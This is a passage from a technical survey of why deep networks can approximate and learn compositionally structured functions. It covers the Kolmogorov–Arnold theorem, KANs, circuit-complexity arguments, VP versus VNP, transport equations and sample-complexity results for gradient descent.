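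Both convolutional networks clearly outperformed the fully connected ones, including the one with five layers. Poggio and colleagues take this as support for their view that the advantage comes mainly from locality (each neuron takes inputs only from a small patch) and not from shared weights. But the comparison included no shallow local network, so it can't show how much of the advantage depends on depth.

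## Which functions have this structure?

A composition can be approximated with on the order of ε^(−k/m) parameters only if its parts are smooth and have few inputs. Having few inputs is no restriction by itself, because every continuous function is a composition of additions and functions of one variable. But these one-variable functions can be so rough that approximating them takes as many parameters as approximating f directly. Some smooth functions of many variables are not compositions of equally smooth functions of fewer variables, so functions that arise in practice would have to be special in some way to have this structure. Poggio and several co-authors argue that they are, because a computer can calculate them quickly, and every quick calculation consists of a moderate number of small steps.

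### Every continuous function is a composition

In 1900 David Hilbert asked whether the solutions of a general equation of degree seven, seen as a function of three coefficients, could be composed of continuous functions of two variables. Hilbert expected that they could not. In 1957 Vladimir Arnold, then a student in Moscow, proved that every continuous function of three variables is such a composition. In the same year Arnold's teacher, Andrey Kolmogorov, proved a stronger result, now called the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. Every continuous function on the unit cube has the form

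f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ Φ_i(φ_i1(x₁) + φ_i2(x₂) + … + φ_id(x_d)), with i running from 1 to 2d + 1,

where all the Φ's and φ's are continuous functions of one variable. The inner functions φ are the same for every f, so only the 2d + 1 outer functions Φ_i depend on f. For 20 variables there are 41 outer functions, 820 inner functions and 819 additions of two numbers.

The construction cuts each axis into short intervals with narrow gaps between them, which divides most of the unit cube into small cubes. The inner functions are almost constant on each interval and are chosen so that the sum φ_i1(x₁) + … + φ_id(x_d) falls in a different interval of the real line for each small cube. The outer function Φ_i can then take a separately chosen value on each small cube.

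The sum has 2d + 1 terms to handle points in the gaps. Each term uses a shifted copy of the grid, and the shifts ensure that any one coordinate of x falls into a gap in at most one copy. Therefore x lies inside a small cube in at least d + 1 copies. Each Φ_i returns the value of f on the small cube divided by d + 1. Then d + 1 of the terms for these copies add up to almost exactly f(x), and the other d terms add at most d/(d + 1) times the maximum of |f|. Repeating the step on the remaining error with finer cubes multiplies the maximum error by at most nearly d/(d + 1) each time, so the corrections add up to f.

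### Why this doesn't defeat the lower bounds

With ten intervals per axis, 20 variables give 10^20 small cubes. If the inner functions take values between 0 and 1, their sum lies between 0 and 20, so each cube gets an average length of 2 × 10^(−19) in that range. Φ_i has to change from the value of f on one cube to its value on another over distances this small. Standard 64-bit numbers near 10 are about 2 × 10^(−15) apart, which is too coarse to distinguish the cubes.

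Counting bits shows that no choice of inner and outer functions avoids this roughness. Suppose that for every Lipschitz f, a change of δ in the input of an outer function changes its value by at most a constant times δ^α. Describing such a function to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−1/α) bits. The inner functions are the same for every f, so the descriptions of the 2d + 1 outer functions determine f to within (2d + 1)ε. Describing any Lipschitz function of d variables to that accuracy takes on the order of ε^(−d) bits, so α can be at most 1/d. For 20 variables, a change of 10^(−20) in the input can then change the value by about 0.1. Approximating a function of one variable that is this rough takes on the order of ε^(−20) parameters, the same as for a Lipschitz function of 20 variables.

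The inner functions can be Lipschitz, as Buma Fridman showed in 1967, but they can't be continuously differentiable. Anatoli Vitushkin proved that for any fixed continuously differentiable inner functions, some continuous f has no such representation, whatever the outer functions are.

### Smooth functions are not all compositions of smooth parts

Vitushkin had already proved a more general theorem in 1954. Some function of d variables with m continuous derivatives is not a composition of parts with at most k inputs and m′ continuous derivatives each, however many parts we use, if k/m′ < d/m. When the parts must be as smooth as the function itself (m′ = m), such a function exists for every k < d.

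The two ratios, k/m′ and d/m, are effective dimensions, and a proof that Kolmogorov published in 1955 explains why they appear. For a fixed graph with s parts and a fixed bound on their derivatives, we can specify f to within ε by specifying each part to within a constant times ε, which takes on the order of ε^(−k/m′) bits per part. Specifying an arbitrary function in the smoothness class of order m takes on the order of ε^(−d/m) bits. When d/m is larger than k/m′, this exceeds the total for the s parts once ε is small enough, however large s is, so every graph misses some functions in the class. The functions that each graph covers under a given bound form such a thin set that even all graphs and all bounds together leave some function out.

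Functions of 20 variables with ten derivatives have effective dimension 20/10 = 2, and functions of two variables with two derivatives have effective dimension 2/2 = 1. Because the first dimension is larger, some functions of 20 variables with ten derivatives are not compositions of twice-differentiable functions of two variables. The proof is a counting argument that doesn't construct such a function, so it can't show whether a particular function lacks the structure.

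### Irrelevant or relevant?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 reading Kolmogorov's formula as a neural network with two hidden layers. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio replied in 1989 with a note subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant". They objected that the inner functions are too rough for a network that has to generalise from examples, because a small error in the input can change the output a great deal. They also objected that the outer functions depend on f in an unknown way, so they don't come from a family with a fixed number of adjustable parameters.

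Věra Kůrková replied in "Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant" (1991) that both objections concern exact representation, whereas a network only has to approximate f. Weighted sums of sigmoidal neurons can approximate any continuous function of one variable, including the rough ones in the formula. Replacing those functions with such sums gives networks with two hidden layers that can approximate any continuous f. Her estimate of their size, published a year later, grows exponentially with d, so the theorem can be used to prove universality but not to avoid the curse of dimensionality.

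### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues revived the idea in 2024 with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). An ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed activation function in each neuron. A KAN has an adjustable function of one variable on each connection, usually a weighted sum of cubic B-splines, and its neurons only add. Kolmogorov's formula is a KAN with two layers, but a KAN can have any number of layers and any width.

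The extra layers can make the one-variable functions much smoother. Liu and colleagues give the example

exp((sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))/2).

Three layers can compute exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) using squares, sines and one exponential, while a two-layer representation may need non-smooth functions. Multiplication takes two layers, because it can be written with sums and squares as xy = ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2.

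Their approximation theorem assumes that f is exactly a composition of this kind, with one-variable functions that have four continuous derivatives. Cubic splines on G intervals then give an error of order G^(−4), so reaching error ε takes N of order ε^(−1/4) for every d. The exponent 1/4 is k/m in the notation used for compositions, with k = 1 and m = 4. The constant depends on f and on the composition, so it can grow with d. By Vitushkin's argument, for every s < 4d, some functions with s derivatives do not meet the assumption. For 20 variables, that includes some functions with 79 derivatives.

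Liu and colleagues tested KANs on functions with known formulas, including one of 100 variables, and found errors close to the predicted rate. These functions satisfy the assumption by design. Later in 2024, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared KANs with ordinary networks, giving both the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. The KANs were better only at fitting symbolic formulas, and the ordinary networks did better on image, text, audio and general machine-learning tasks. The KANs lost their advantage on formulas when the ordinary networks used B-spline activation functions.

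A 2025 comparison by Yixuan Wang, Jonathan Siegel, Liu and Thomas Hou was more favourable to KANs. They proved that a KAN can reproduce an ordinary network of comparable size, while an ordinary network may need G times as many parameters to reproduce a KAN. In their experiments, KANs also learned fast oscillations more readily. None of these comparisons determines whether ordinary data come from a composition of smooth one-variable functions.

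### From a quick calculation to a function graph

Poggio and Maia Fraser conjectured in 2024 that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning it has a function graph with at most polynomially many constituents, each with at most k inputs. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) uses the same definition and makes explicit that k must not depend on d. *Position* contains a proof of the conjecture, and Poggio gives another version of the proof that also constructs a neural network.

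A function is "efficiently computable" if a Turing machine can calculate it in a number of steps T that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the head reads one symbol, rewrites it and moves by at most one cell, following a finite list of rules.

The proof first turns the run of the machine into a circuit. In T steps the head can visit only about T cells, so a table with one row per step and one column per cell can record the whole run. Each entry holds the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the head's internal state. An entry takes a fixed number of bits and depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, so a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it. About T² copies of this circuit reproduce the run. *Position* cites a simulation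 that needs only on the order of T log T gates. For a million steps, that is about 20 million gates (with the constant set to 1), compared with 10^12 copies of the small circuit.

Next, every gate must have few inputs, so *Position* replaces each gate that has many inputs with a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 gates in four levels. The resulting function graph has k = 2 and polynomially many nodes.

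Finally, a few neurons replace each gate. When a and b are 0 or 1, we have

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1), a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), NOT a = 1 − a.

Connecting networks for the individual gates in the same way as the circuit gives a deep network that computes the same bits exactly. If f needs t bits of output for an error of ε = 2^(−t), the network's size grows like a power of t = log₂(1/ε), far more slowly than ε^(−k/m) as ε shrinks.

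The lower bounds for smoothness classes still hold, because most functions in such a class have no short calculation. Claude Shannon proved the analogous result for functions of bits in 1949 by counting circuits. There are 2^(2^20) functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of 20 bits, and circuits with fewer than 30,000 two-input gates can compute only a tiny fraction of them. For strings of 100 bits, most functions need more than 10^27 gates.

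### Bits are not real numbers

The theorem concerns a network that takes the bits of x as input, whereas the networks in approximation theory take x itself. Computing the bits from x is the difficult part. The tenth binary digit of x switches between 0 and 1 1,023 times as x goes from 0 to 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate these jumps with steep ramps, where its output is between 0 and 1. Near x = 1/2 all ten digits change at once, and a circuit that receives ten such intermediate values can return a meaningless output.

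For Lipschitz functions, the shifted grids from Kolmogorov's construction fix this. We build 2d + 1 copies of the network, each of which reads the digits of a slightly different shift of x. If the ramps are narrow enough, each coordinate falls on a ramp in at most one copy, so at least d + 1 copies read the correct digits and give results close to f(x). These are more than half of the copies, so the median of all the results is also close to f(x). A ReLU network can find the median by comparing pairs of numbers. The number of copies grows linearly with d (20 variables need 41 copies), so the size stays polynomial.

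The theorem also applies only at a fixed precision. Twenty bits require a different, larger circuit than ten, so f as a function of real numbers corresponds to a sequence of graphs rather than a single one. Poggio notes that an efficient procedure can generate the whole sequence, so the circuits are not arbitrary.

Poggio's definition requires the running time to be polynomial in the number of bits per input and output, for a fixed function and fixed d. The polynomial may contain any constant, even one like 2^d. For d = 20, a sum of all 2^20 products of distinct variables with arbitrary short weights satisfies this definition, although evaluating it takes about a million multiplications. To draw conclusions about the curse, we need a family of functions, one for each d, whose running time is polynomial in d as well. *Position* includes this condition because it measures running time against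 the length of the whole input.

### Gates are steep

The bound ε^(−k/m) is useful only if the constituents have bounded derivatives and moderate Lipschitz constants, and a circuit guarantees neither. A continuous version of the tenth binary digit must change between 0 and 1 over a distance of about 2^(−10), which requires a slope of at least 1,024, and every further digit doubles this.

The gates are also a problem. Poggio suggests replacing each one with a smooth function that agrees with it when the inputs are 0 or 1 and stays close to it nearby. This function has to be almost flat near 0 and 1, so it must climb in between. If it is flat up to 1/4 and from 3/4 onward, its slope reaches at least 2 and its second derivative at least 16. For a circuit with 100 levels, the general bound on error growth then contains a factor of at least 2^100, or about 10^30.

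Errors don't actually grow in this circuit, because the flat regions remove them at every level. But this argument relies on the gates and doesn't use the theorem on smooth compositions. *Position* combines the two theorems to derive its main corollary, that deep networks of polynomial size approximate every efficiently computable function. The theorems can't be combined as stated, because the second needs smooth parts and the first supplies gates. The corollary is still true for Lipschitz functions, which can be proved by replacing the gates one at a time and repairing the digits.

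### Does the property cover too much?

Every continuous function of real numbers can be built from parts with few inputs each, if there is no bound on how rough the parts can be. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem gives a construction with 1,680 parts for 20 variables. For functions of bits, requiring a small graph of such parts excludes almost everything, as Shannon's counting argument shows, but nobody can compute the excluded functions when the inputs are long. Every program that finishes in reasonable time computes a compositionally sparse function. Sparsity therefore can't explain why networks do well on image recognition and badly on encryption, since both are sparse.

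*Position* treats this breadth as a strength. It calls the requirement "surprisingly mild" and concludes that the property is very probably present in all current learning problems. In its discussion of learning, it describes sparsity as necessary for an efficient representation but not sufficient for finding one from examples. This concedes most of the objection. Efficient computability explains why a small network exists, but success on particular tasks has to be explained by narrower properties.

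*Position* discusses two narrower candidates. Under the manifold hypothesis, the inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional curved surface inside the large space. If photographs of a face vary only with the angle and the lighting, for example, a million pixels depend on a handful of numbers. *Position* objects that real data deviate from the smooth surfaces assumed in theoretical work, and that no known practical algorithm reliably finds the map to the few underlying coordinates. In the multi-index model, f(x) = g(Lx), L forms a few weighted sums of the variables and g is a function of those sums. With three weighted sums of 1,000 variables, N is governed by the three inputs of g. Both candidates are compositions in which an inner map reduces many numbers to a few. They are more informative than a property shared by every feasible calculation because they can be wrong for a given data set.

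### Two polynomials with the same number of terms

The number of terms in a function doesn't determine whether it has a short calculation. The determinant and the permanent are the standard example. For a v × v matrix, both are sums of v! products, each containing one entry from every row and no two from the same column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, and the permanent adds them all. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, e), the determinant is ae − bc and the permanent is ae + bc. A 20 × 20 matrix has d = 400 entries, and each polynomial has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 terms.

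The determinant is nevertheless easy to calculate. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it, so we can create zeros below the diagonal and then multiply the diagonal entries. This takes about v³/3 multiplications, or about 2,700 for v = 20 and 330,000 for v = 100. This step does change the permanent. If all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1, the permanent is 2, but after subtracting the first row from the second it is 0. The best known exact methods for the permanent take about 2^v steps, which is about a million for v = 20 and 10^30 for v = 100.

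Lance Fortnow explains the theory behind this gap in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit combines variables and constants by addition and multiplication and can reuse intermediate results, so it is a function graph in which every constituent is a sum or a product. VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomial-size circuits and whose degree and number of variables grow polynomially. The determinant is in VP. Row elimination needs divisions, but Stuart Berkowitz found a method that uses only additions and multiplications. VNP contains the families that are sums of a VP polynomial over all settings of polynomially many extra variables to 0 or 1, which can mean exponentially many terms. Leslie Valiant proved in the 1970s that the permanent is among the hardest families in VNP, so a polynomial-size circuit for it would make the two classes equal.

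On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different, each with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson (2026) compares them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs size at least 2^(c(log v)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. So no polynomial-size function graph built from sums and products computes the permanent exactly.

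Anthropic's bound grows faster than any power of v, but it overtakes them slowly. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it exceeds v³ only when v is above 2^27, or about 134 million. The permanent probably needs far larger circuits than anyone has proved. Earlier, *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proved that removing a single sum over 0 and 1 from a formula sometimes requires a much larger formula, and identified this as a basic difference between the two polynomials.

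None of this shows that the permanent lacks compositional structure in the sense of *Position*, which allows any operation on a few bits. Valiant showed that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As Fortnow explains in a post on Computational Complexity, nobody knows whether the permanent can be computed in polynomial time, and VP ≠ VNP would not settle the question, because circuits that work on bits may be much more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply.

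The proofs also concern exact arithmetic, whereas approximation theory allows an error. Suppose the entries lie between 0 and 1, and divide the permanent by v! so that it becomes the average of v! products, each between 0 and 1. If we pick M of the products at random, the chance that their average is off by more than ε/2 at a given matrix falls exponentially with M. Checking a grid of (2v/ε)^(v²) matrices is enough to cover the whole cube, so some choice of about

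M = (2/ε²)·v²·ln(2v/ε)

products works for every matrix at once. For v = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2 billion products instead of 10^158. A deep network can therefore approximate the scaled permanent with a size that is polynomial in v and 1/ε.

This is a modest result. When the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, the scaled permanent averages 2^(−v), so for v = 100 the zero function is accurate for almost every matrix. Relative error is a more demanding measure, but in 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised algorithm that reaches any fixed relative error in polynomial time for matrices without negative entries. How hard the permanent is to compute therefore depends on whether we need the exact value and on which matrices we allow.

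### Solutions of transport equations

We can sometimes prove that a function has compositional structure if it comes from a known equation. Dahmen (2022), in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*, does this for equations that describe how a flow carries something along, such as smoke in the wind. The solution gives the concentration at each place and time, and it also depends on parameters that describe the wind. With three space dimensions, time and 20 parameters, it is a function of 24 variables.

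Smoothness doesn't help much with transport equations. If a sharp-edged cloud moves along a line with speed y, the concentration at position x and time t is u₀(x − ty), where u₀ is the initial concentration. Changing y moves the edge, so the concentration at a fixed place can jump. Low-rank formats and similar methods work well for equations that smooth out these edges, such as the heat equation, because the solution then depends very smoothly on the parameters. For transport equations, they have to represent an edge in a different place for every y. But as a composition, u₀(x − ty) takes only one multiplication, one subtraction and one function of a single variable.

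In general, the concentration at a given place and time follows from tracing the path of the air backwards to its starting point and reading off the initial concentration there. If nothing adds smoke along the way, the solution is the initial profile composed with the map that takes a place, a time and the parameters to the starting point. Dahmen's main task is to show that a small network can approximate this map. Suppose the wind depends on the parameters in a simple way, as a fixed field plus a weighted sum of P other fields with the parameters as weights. Each field has only the space variables as inputs, and the parameters enter only through multiplication and addition. In three dimensions, a network then reaches an error of ε with on the order of

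P·(e^(BT)/ε)⁴·(log₂(e^(BT)/ε))²

parameters, where T is the length of time and B is a Lipschitz constant for the wind. The exponent 4 counts three space dimensions and time. The number of wind parameters P is only a factor in front.

For P = 20 and ε = 0.01, Dahmen's count is about 9 × 10^10 parameters, ignoring e^(BT) and other constants. The general bound for a Lipschitz function of 24 variables is 10^48. Doubling P doubles Dahmen's count but multiplies the general bound by 10^40. The factor e^(BT) bounds how far apart two nearby paths can drift. Including it raises Dahmen's count to about 7 × 10^12 for BT = 1, and the count becomes impractically large for strong winds over long times.

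Dahmen's definition of sparsity adds conditions that the computability theorem leaves out. It measures how many variables each part depends on, counting a linear part as having one input and the identity as having none, because neither needs further approximation. It also controls the Lipschitz constants of the later parts taken together. Without this control the definition would be of little use, because the same f can also be written as a composition of arbitrarily rough parts. Dahmen then proves that if the wind, the initial profile and any sources are sparse in this sense, so is the solution.

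### Structure inside a trained network

For language and images there is no equation to start from, and the evidence is indirect. *Position* cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced which internal signals influenced its answer, "Austin". One group of signals corresponded to Texas and another to the idea of a capital, and the answer depended on both. The network had combined two smaller steps, finding the state and then its capital.

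This shows that the network's calculation is compositional for one kind of question, but other networks may reach the same answers by different steps. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* points out that a function can have several graphs, so examples of its inputs and outputs may not reveal which graph produced them.

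## Can a network learn the structure from data?

A small network exists for every composition of smooth functions with few inputs, but we have to find its weights from examples. Composition reduces the number of examples n that we need much as it reduces the number of parameters, because the exponent no longer depends on d. Computation is the harder problem, because under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can learn every function that has a small function graph. The proofs that gradient descent succeeds mostly cover functions whose output correlates with their simplest parts.

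### Fewer inputs, fewer examples

For a smoothness class, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below order n^(−2m/(2m + d)) from n noisy examples. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, proved that a neural network can achieve order n^(−2m/(2m + k)), up to a power of log n, if f is composed of parts with at most k inputs each. They had in mind complex technical systems in which each module processes a few quantities and passes on the result.

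This rate comes from balancing two errors. A network with N parameters can approximate the composition with a squared error of order N^(−2m/k). Fitting N parameters to n noisy examples adds a squared error of order N/n, because every parameter fits some of the noise. The two errors are equal when N = n^(k/(2m + k)). For k = 2, m = 2 and n = 1,000, that gives N = 10 and a squared error of 0.01. For a general function of 20 variables with the same smoothness, reaching that error takes 10^10 parameters and 10^12 examples.

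With m = 2 and all constants set to 1, a squared error of 0.01 takes the following numbers of examples:

| Number of inputs in the exponent (k or d) | Examples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | about 32,000 |
| 8 | 10^6 |
| 20 | 10^12 |
| 100 | 10^52 |

The constants and logarithms can be large. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved the rate for ReLU networks with an extra factor of (log n)³. With this factor, the bound for k = 2 falls to 0.01 only at about 800 million examples. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the factor comes from the proof, not the networks. Apart from this factor, no method can improve on the rate, under a mild condition on the number of inputs in each layer of the composition.

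Both papers assume that most of the network's connections are missing. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* (Kohler and Langer, 2019) showed that fully connected ReLU networks reach the same rate, but with a larger power of log n.

Schmidt-Hieber also showed that a tensor-product basis can't use the structure in this way. He used wavelets, which are short one-variable waves on many scales, multiplied together in every combination. The target was h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has one input and smoothness m. Estimating a product's weight from n noisy examples adds a squared error of at least 1/n, while dropping the product adds the square of its weight. Each product therefore adds at least the smaller of these two errors, whichever products we keep. For some h, these errors sum to at least order n^(−2m/(2m + d)). With 20 variables and m = 2, the wavelets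 need about 10^12 examples to reach a squared error of 0.01, while the best-fitting network needs about 316 by the rate for k = 1.

### What rough parts cost

These rates assume that every part is at least Lipschitz. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also covers rougher parts, such as a square root. Each square root halves the smoothness of the parts that feed into it, as it does in the parameter count.

A part with m = 2 can have a bump of width h and height of order h². If the part's values are near zero, taking their square root raises the bump's height to order h, which a part with m = 1 allows. The examples then come from a function that is effectively less smooth. For k = 2 and a squared error of 0.01, the number of examples needed rises from 1,000 to 10,000 with one square root applied to the part's output, and to a million with two. A Lipschitz part avoids this loss because it enlarges a bump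 by at most a constant factor.

### The best-fitting network and the trained one

All these results describe the network with the smallest mean squared error on the training examples. Nobody knows how to find it in general, because the error has many local minima and saddle points as a function of the weights. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, concludes that practitioners can't use these least-squares estimates and have to rely on gradient descent from random starting weights.

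Schmidt-Hieber's theorem accounts for imperfect training through Δ, the gap between the training error of the network that a method returns and the smallest training error that any network in the class can reach. Up to constants and logarithms, the error on new inputs is the larger of Δ and the rate for compositions. If training stops 0.05 above the minimum, the error stays on the order of 0.05 however many examples we collect. The theorem doesn't bound Δ for gradient descent.

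### More parameters than examples

The balance between N^(−2m/k) and N/n only makes sense if N is smaller than n. Schmidt-Hieber gives AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training examples, as an example of a network where N is far larger than n.

Huang and colleagues cover this case by limiting the size of the weights, as in their approximation bounds, instead of their number. For a composition with L levels and D hidden layers, their bound on the squared error is of order

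n^(−2m/(2L + k(D + L) + 4m)).

This is much slower than the classical rate. For a balanced binary tree with m = 2, the exponent is −1/(4 log₂ d + 2). A squared error of 0.01 then takes the following numbers of examples, again with constants of 1:

| Variables d | Binary tree, bound on the weights | Any smooth function, classical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^28 | 10^6 |
| 64 | 10^52 | 10^34 |
| 128 | 10^60 | 10^66 |
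| 1,024 | 10^84 | 10^514 |

For fewer than about 100 variables, the new bound for trees is weaker than the old bound that ignores the tree. This is partly because Huang and colleagues bound the effect of noise by a term proportional to 1/√n, whereas counting parameters gives 1/n. They don't know whether their rates are the best possible. Their result also applies only to the best-fitting network within the limit on the weights, so it doesn't cover training.

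Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, also allow more parameters than examples. They prove consistency, meaning that the error goes to zero as n grows, but this doesn't determine how fast.

Kohler analysed gradient descent itself. The network is a sum of many small networks, with far more weights than examples and a smooth activation function. With suitable starting weights, step size and number of steps, the trained network's error converges at a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−2m/(2m + d)). The weights stay bounded during training, which prevents overfitting. But the exponent still contains d, and Kohler notes that training only the output weights gives the same rate. A network trained that way is a sum of fixed random functions with adjustable weights, so the theorem doesn't show that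 training discovers any structure.

Kohler and Krzyżak had earlier removed d from the rate for one simple kind of composition, a sum of functions with k inputs each. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) reports that their modified network comes close to the rate n^(−1/(1 + k)) for functions slightly rougher than Lipschitz ones. At that rate, a squared error of 0.01 takes a million examples for k = 2, compared with 10^42 for 20 variables without the structure.

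### Small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn

Every efficiently computable function has a small network, but that doesn't mean we can find the network from examples. *Position* cites a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse, and multiplying two large primes is a likely example. If they exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of some polynomial size, whatever form its answer takes.

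The proof builds a function f that looks random. The construction uses a secret key, say 128 random bits, and a public rule that turns any key into two new keys, a left one and a right one. To compute f(x), we read the bits of x in order, replace the current key with its left key for a 0 or its right key for a 1, and return the first bit of the last key. With 100 input bits this takes 100 short steps, so f has a small function graph.

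Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that, for a suitable rule, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the values of f from coin flips, even if it can choose the inputs. An efficient learner that predicted f at new inputs noticeably better than chance would let us distinguish the two, because no learner can predict coin flips. So no such learner exists.

Two hundred random examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right key among the 2^128 possible keys, because a wrong key agrees with all 200 examples with a probability of about 2^(−200). But there isn't enough computing power to find it by trying every key, which would take about 10 trillion years at 10^18 keys per second.

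Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem is also about the hardest circuits of a given size. The functions behind photographs or sentences may be easier to learn, and some kinds of function provably are.

### Why parity fails and a staircase succeeds

Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent variables, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and f is the parity (the product) of ten of them, but we don't know which ten. Computing f takes only nine multiplications.

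The gradient of the squared error for a weight w is the average of 2(g − f)·φ, where g is the network's output and φ is the derivative of g with respect to w. So f affects the gradient only through the average of f·φ, which is its correlation with φ. There are C(100, 10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 parities. The product of two different parities averages to zero, so they behave like perpendicular axes, with the correlations of φ as the coordinates of a vector. If φ has mean square 1, the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1. For most parities the correlation is therefore at most about 2 × 10^(−7).

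An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n, so noise hides the signal until n is around 10^13. With fewer examples, the gradient is practically the same for almost all possible targets, and training can't move toward the right one. However, we can learn a parity by solving linear equations. If we write each input as 0 or 1, each example gives a linear equation (modulo 2) in 100 unknowns, one for whether each variable belongs to the product. Slightly more than 100 examples are enough to solve these equations.

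A staircase function contains the same parity but adds the shorter products that lead up to it:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

The ten variables can again be any of the 100, in any order. The function f has a correlation of 1 with x₁ and 0 with every other single variable, so checking all 100 variables identifies x₁. Among the 99 products of x₁ with another variable, only x₁x₂ has a correlation of 1, which identifies x₂, and the remaining variables are found the same way. The ten steps take 955 checks in total. With 1,000 examples, each estimated correlation is off by about 0.1, which is small enough to tell 1 from 0.

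Gradient descent can follow the same path, because each short product moves the relevant weights in the right direction. *Position* cites a 2021 proof by Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors that specially designed deep networks, trained one layer at a time, learn staircase functions in polynomial time.

A missing step makes the problem harder. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the output doesn't correlate with x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, so after finding x₁ we have to search 156,849 sets of three more variables. Abbe and co-authors call the largest number of variables that a function adds in one step its leap. The parity of ten variables has leap 10 and the staircase has leap 1, although both have small function graphs.

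### Finding a few directions among many

For a multi-index model f(x) = g(Lx), *Position* describes training in two phases. A search phase finds the few weighted sums of the inputs that g depends on, and then a descent phase fits g. The search phase can use most of the training examples.

Suppose the target is g(u·x), where u has length 1 and the d inputs are independent and normally distributed. A neuron starts with a random direction w, whose overlap ρ = w·u is about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 variables. The gradient's pull toward u doesn't depend on ρ if g is a straight line, is proportional to ρ if g(t) = t² − 1, and is proportional to ρ² if g(t) = t³ − 3t. In general, it is proportional to ρ^(p−1), where p is the information exponent of g, so when p is high, the pull is close to zero at the start of training.

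Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2021 that training needs on the order of d^(p−1) examples, up to logarithms, if it uses each example only once and p is at least 3. With 1,000 variables and p = 4, that is about a billion examples. But if training reuses examples, a network with one hidden layer can learn any polynomial g from slightly more than order d examples, as Jason Lee and co-authors proved in 2024. *Position* points out that most proofs of this kind concern networks with one or two hidden layers and training procedures that practitioners seldom use.

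For targets with several levels of structure, each layer of a network can make the next one easier to learn. In 2025, Yatin Dandi and co-authors studied functions that reduce the d inputs to a smaller number of features, reduce those further, and then return one number. Once the first layer has found the features, the next layer faces a problem with fewer variables. They proved that a network with two hidden layers can learn such functions from far fewer examples than a shallow one. For functions that require more layers, they have only a partial guarantee, which depends on further conditions. In 2026, Leonardo Defilippis and co-authors studied the optimal scaling laws for hierarchical multi-index models.

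### Learning a hierarchy of rules

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for any number of layers. The target comes from the random hierarchy model, which Francesco Cagnetta and co-authors introduced. The model replaces a label with a short list of symbols, say two, then replaces each of these with two new symbols, and so on for L levels. Each replacement uses one of r rules, picked at random. With L = 4, the result is a string of 16 symbols, and the task is to recover the label from it. No two symbols produce the same pair, so anyone who knew the rules could work backwards through the levels.

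Cagnetta and co-authors conjectured that a deep network needs on the order of r^L examples and a shallow one r^d, where d is the length of the string. For r = 4 and d = 16, r^L is 256 and r^d is about 4.3 billion. Ren and colleagues proved the claim about deep networks with a slightly larger exponent. The claim about shallow networks is still a conjecture, supported by experiments and a heuristic argument.

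In the proof, the network is trained one layer at a time, starting with the layer that reads the string. The label influences a pair of neighbouring symbols only through the symbol that produced the pair, so all pairs that come from the same symbol have the same statistical relation to the label. A layer that learns to predict the label from one pair gives these pairs nearly the same output. This in effect undoes one level of rules, so the next layer works with a string half as long. The random choice of rules weakens the correlation with the label by a factor of about √r per level. Since a correlation of size c takes about 1/c² examples to detect, L levels take about r^L examples.

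Ren and colleagues connect the network in advance to match the tree, so training has to find only the rules, not the function graph. They also prove the result for training one layer at a time, whereas practitioners usually train all layers together.

### Showing the intermediate steps

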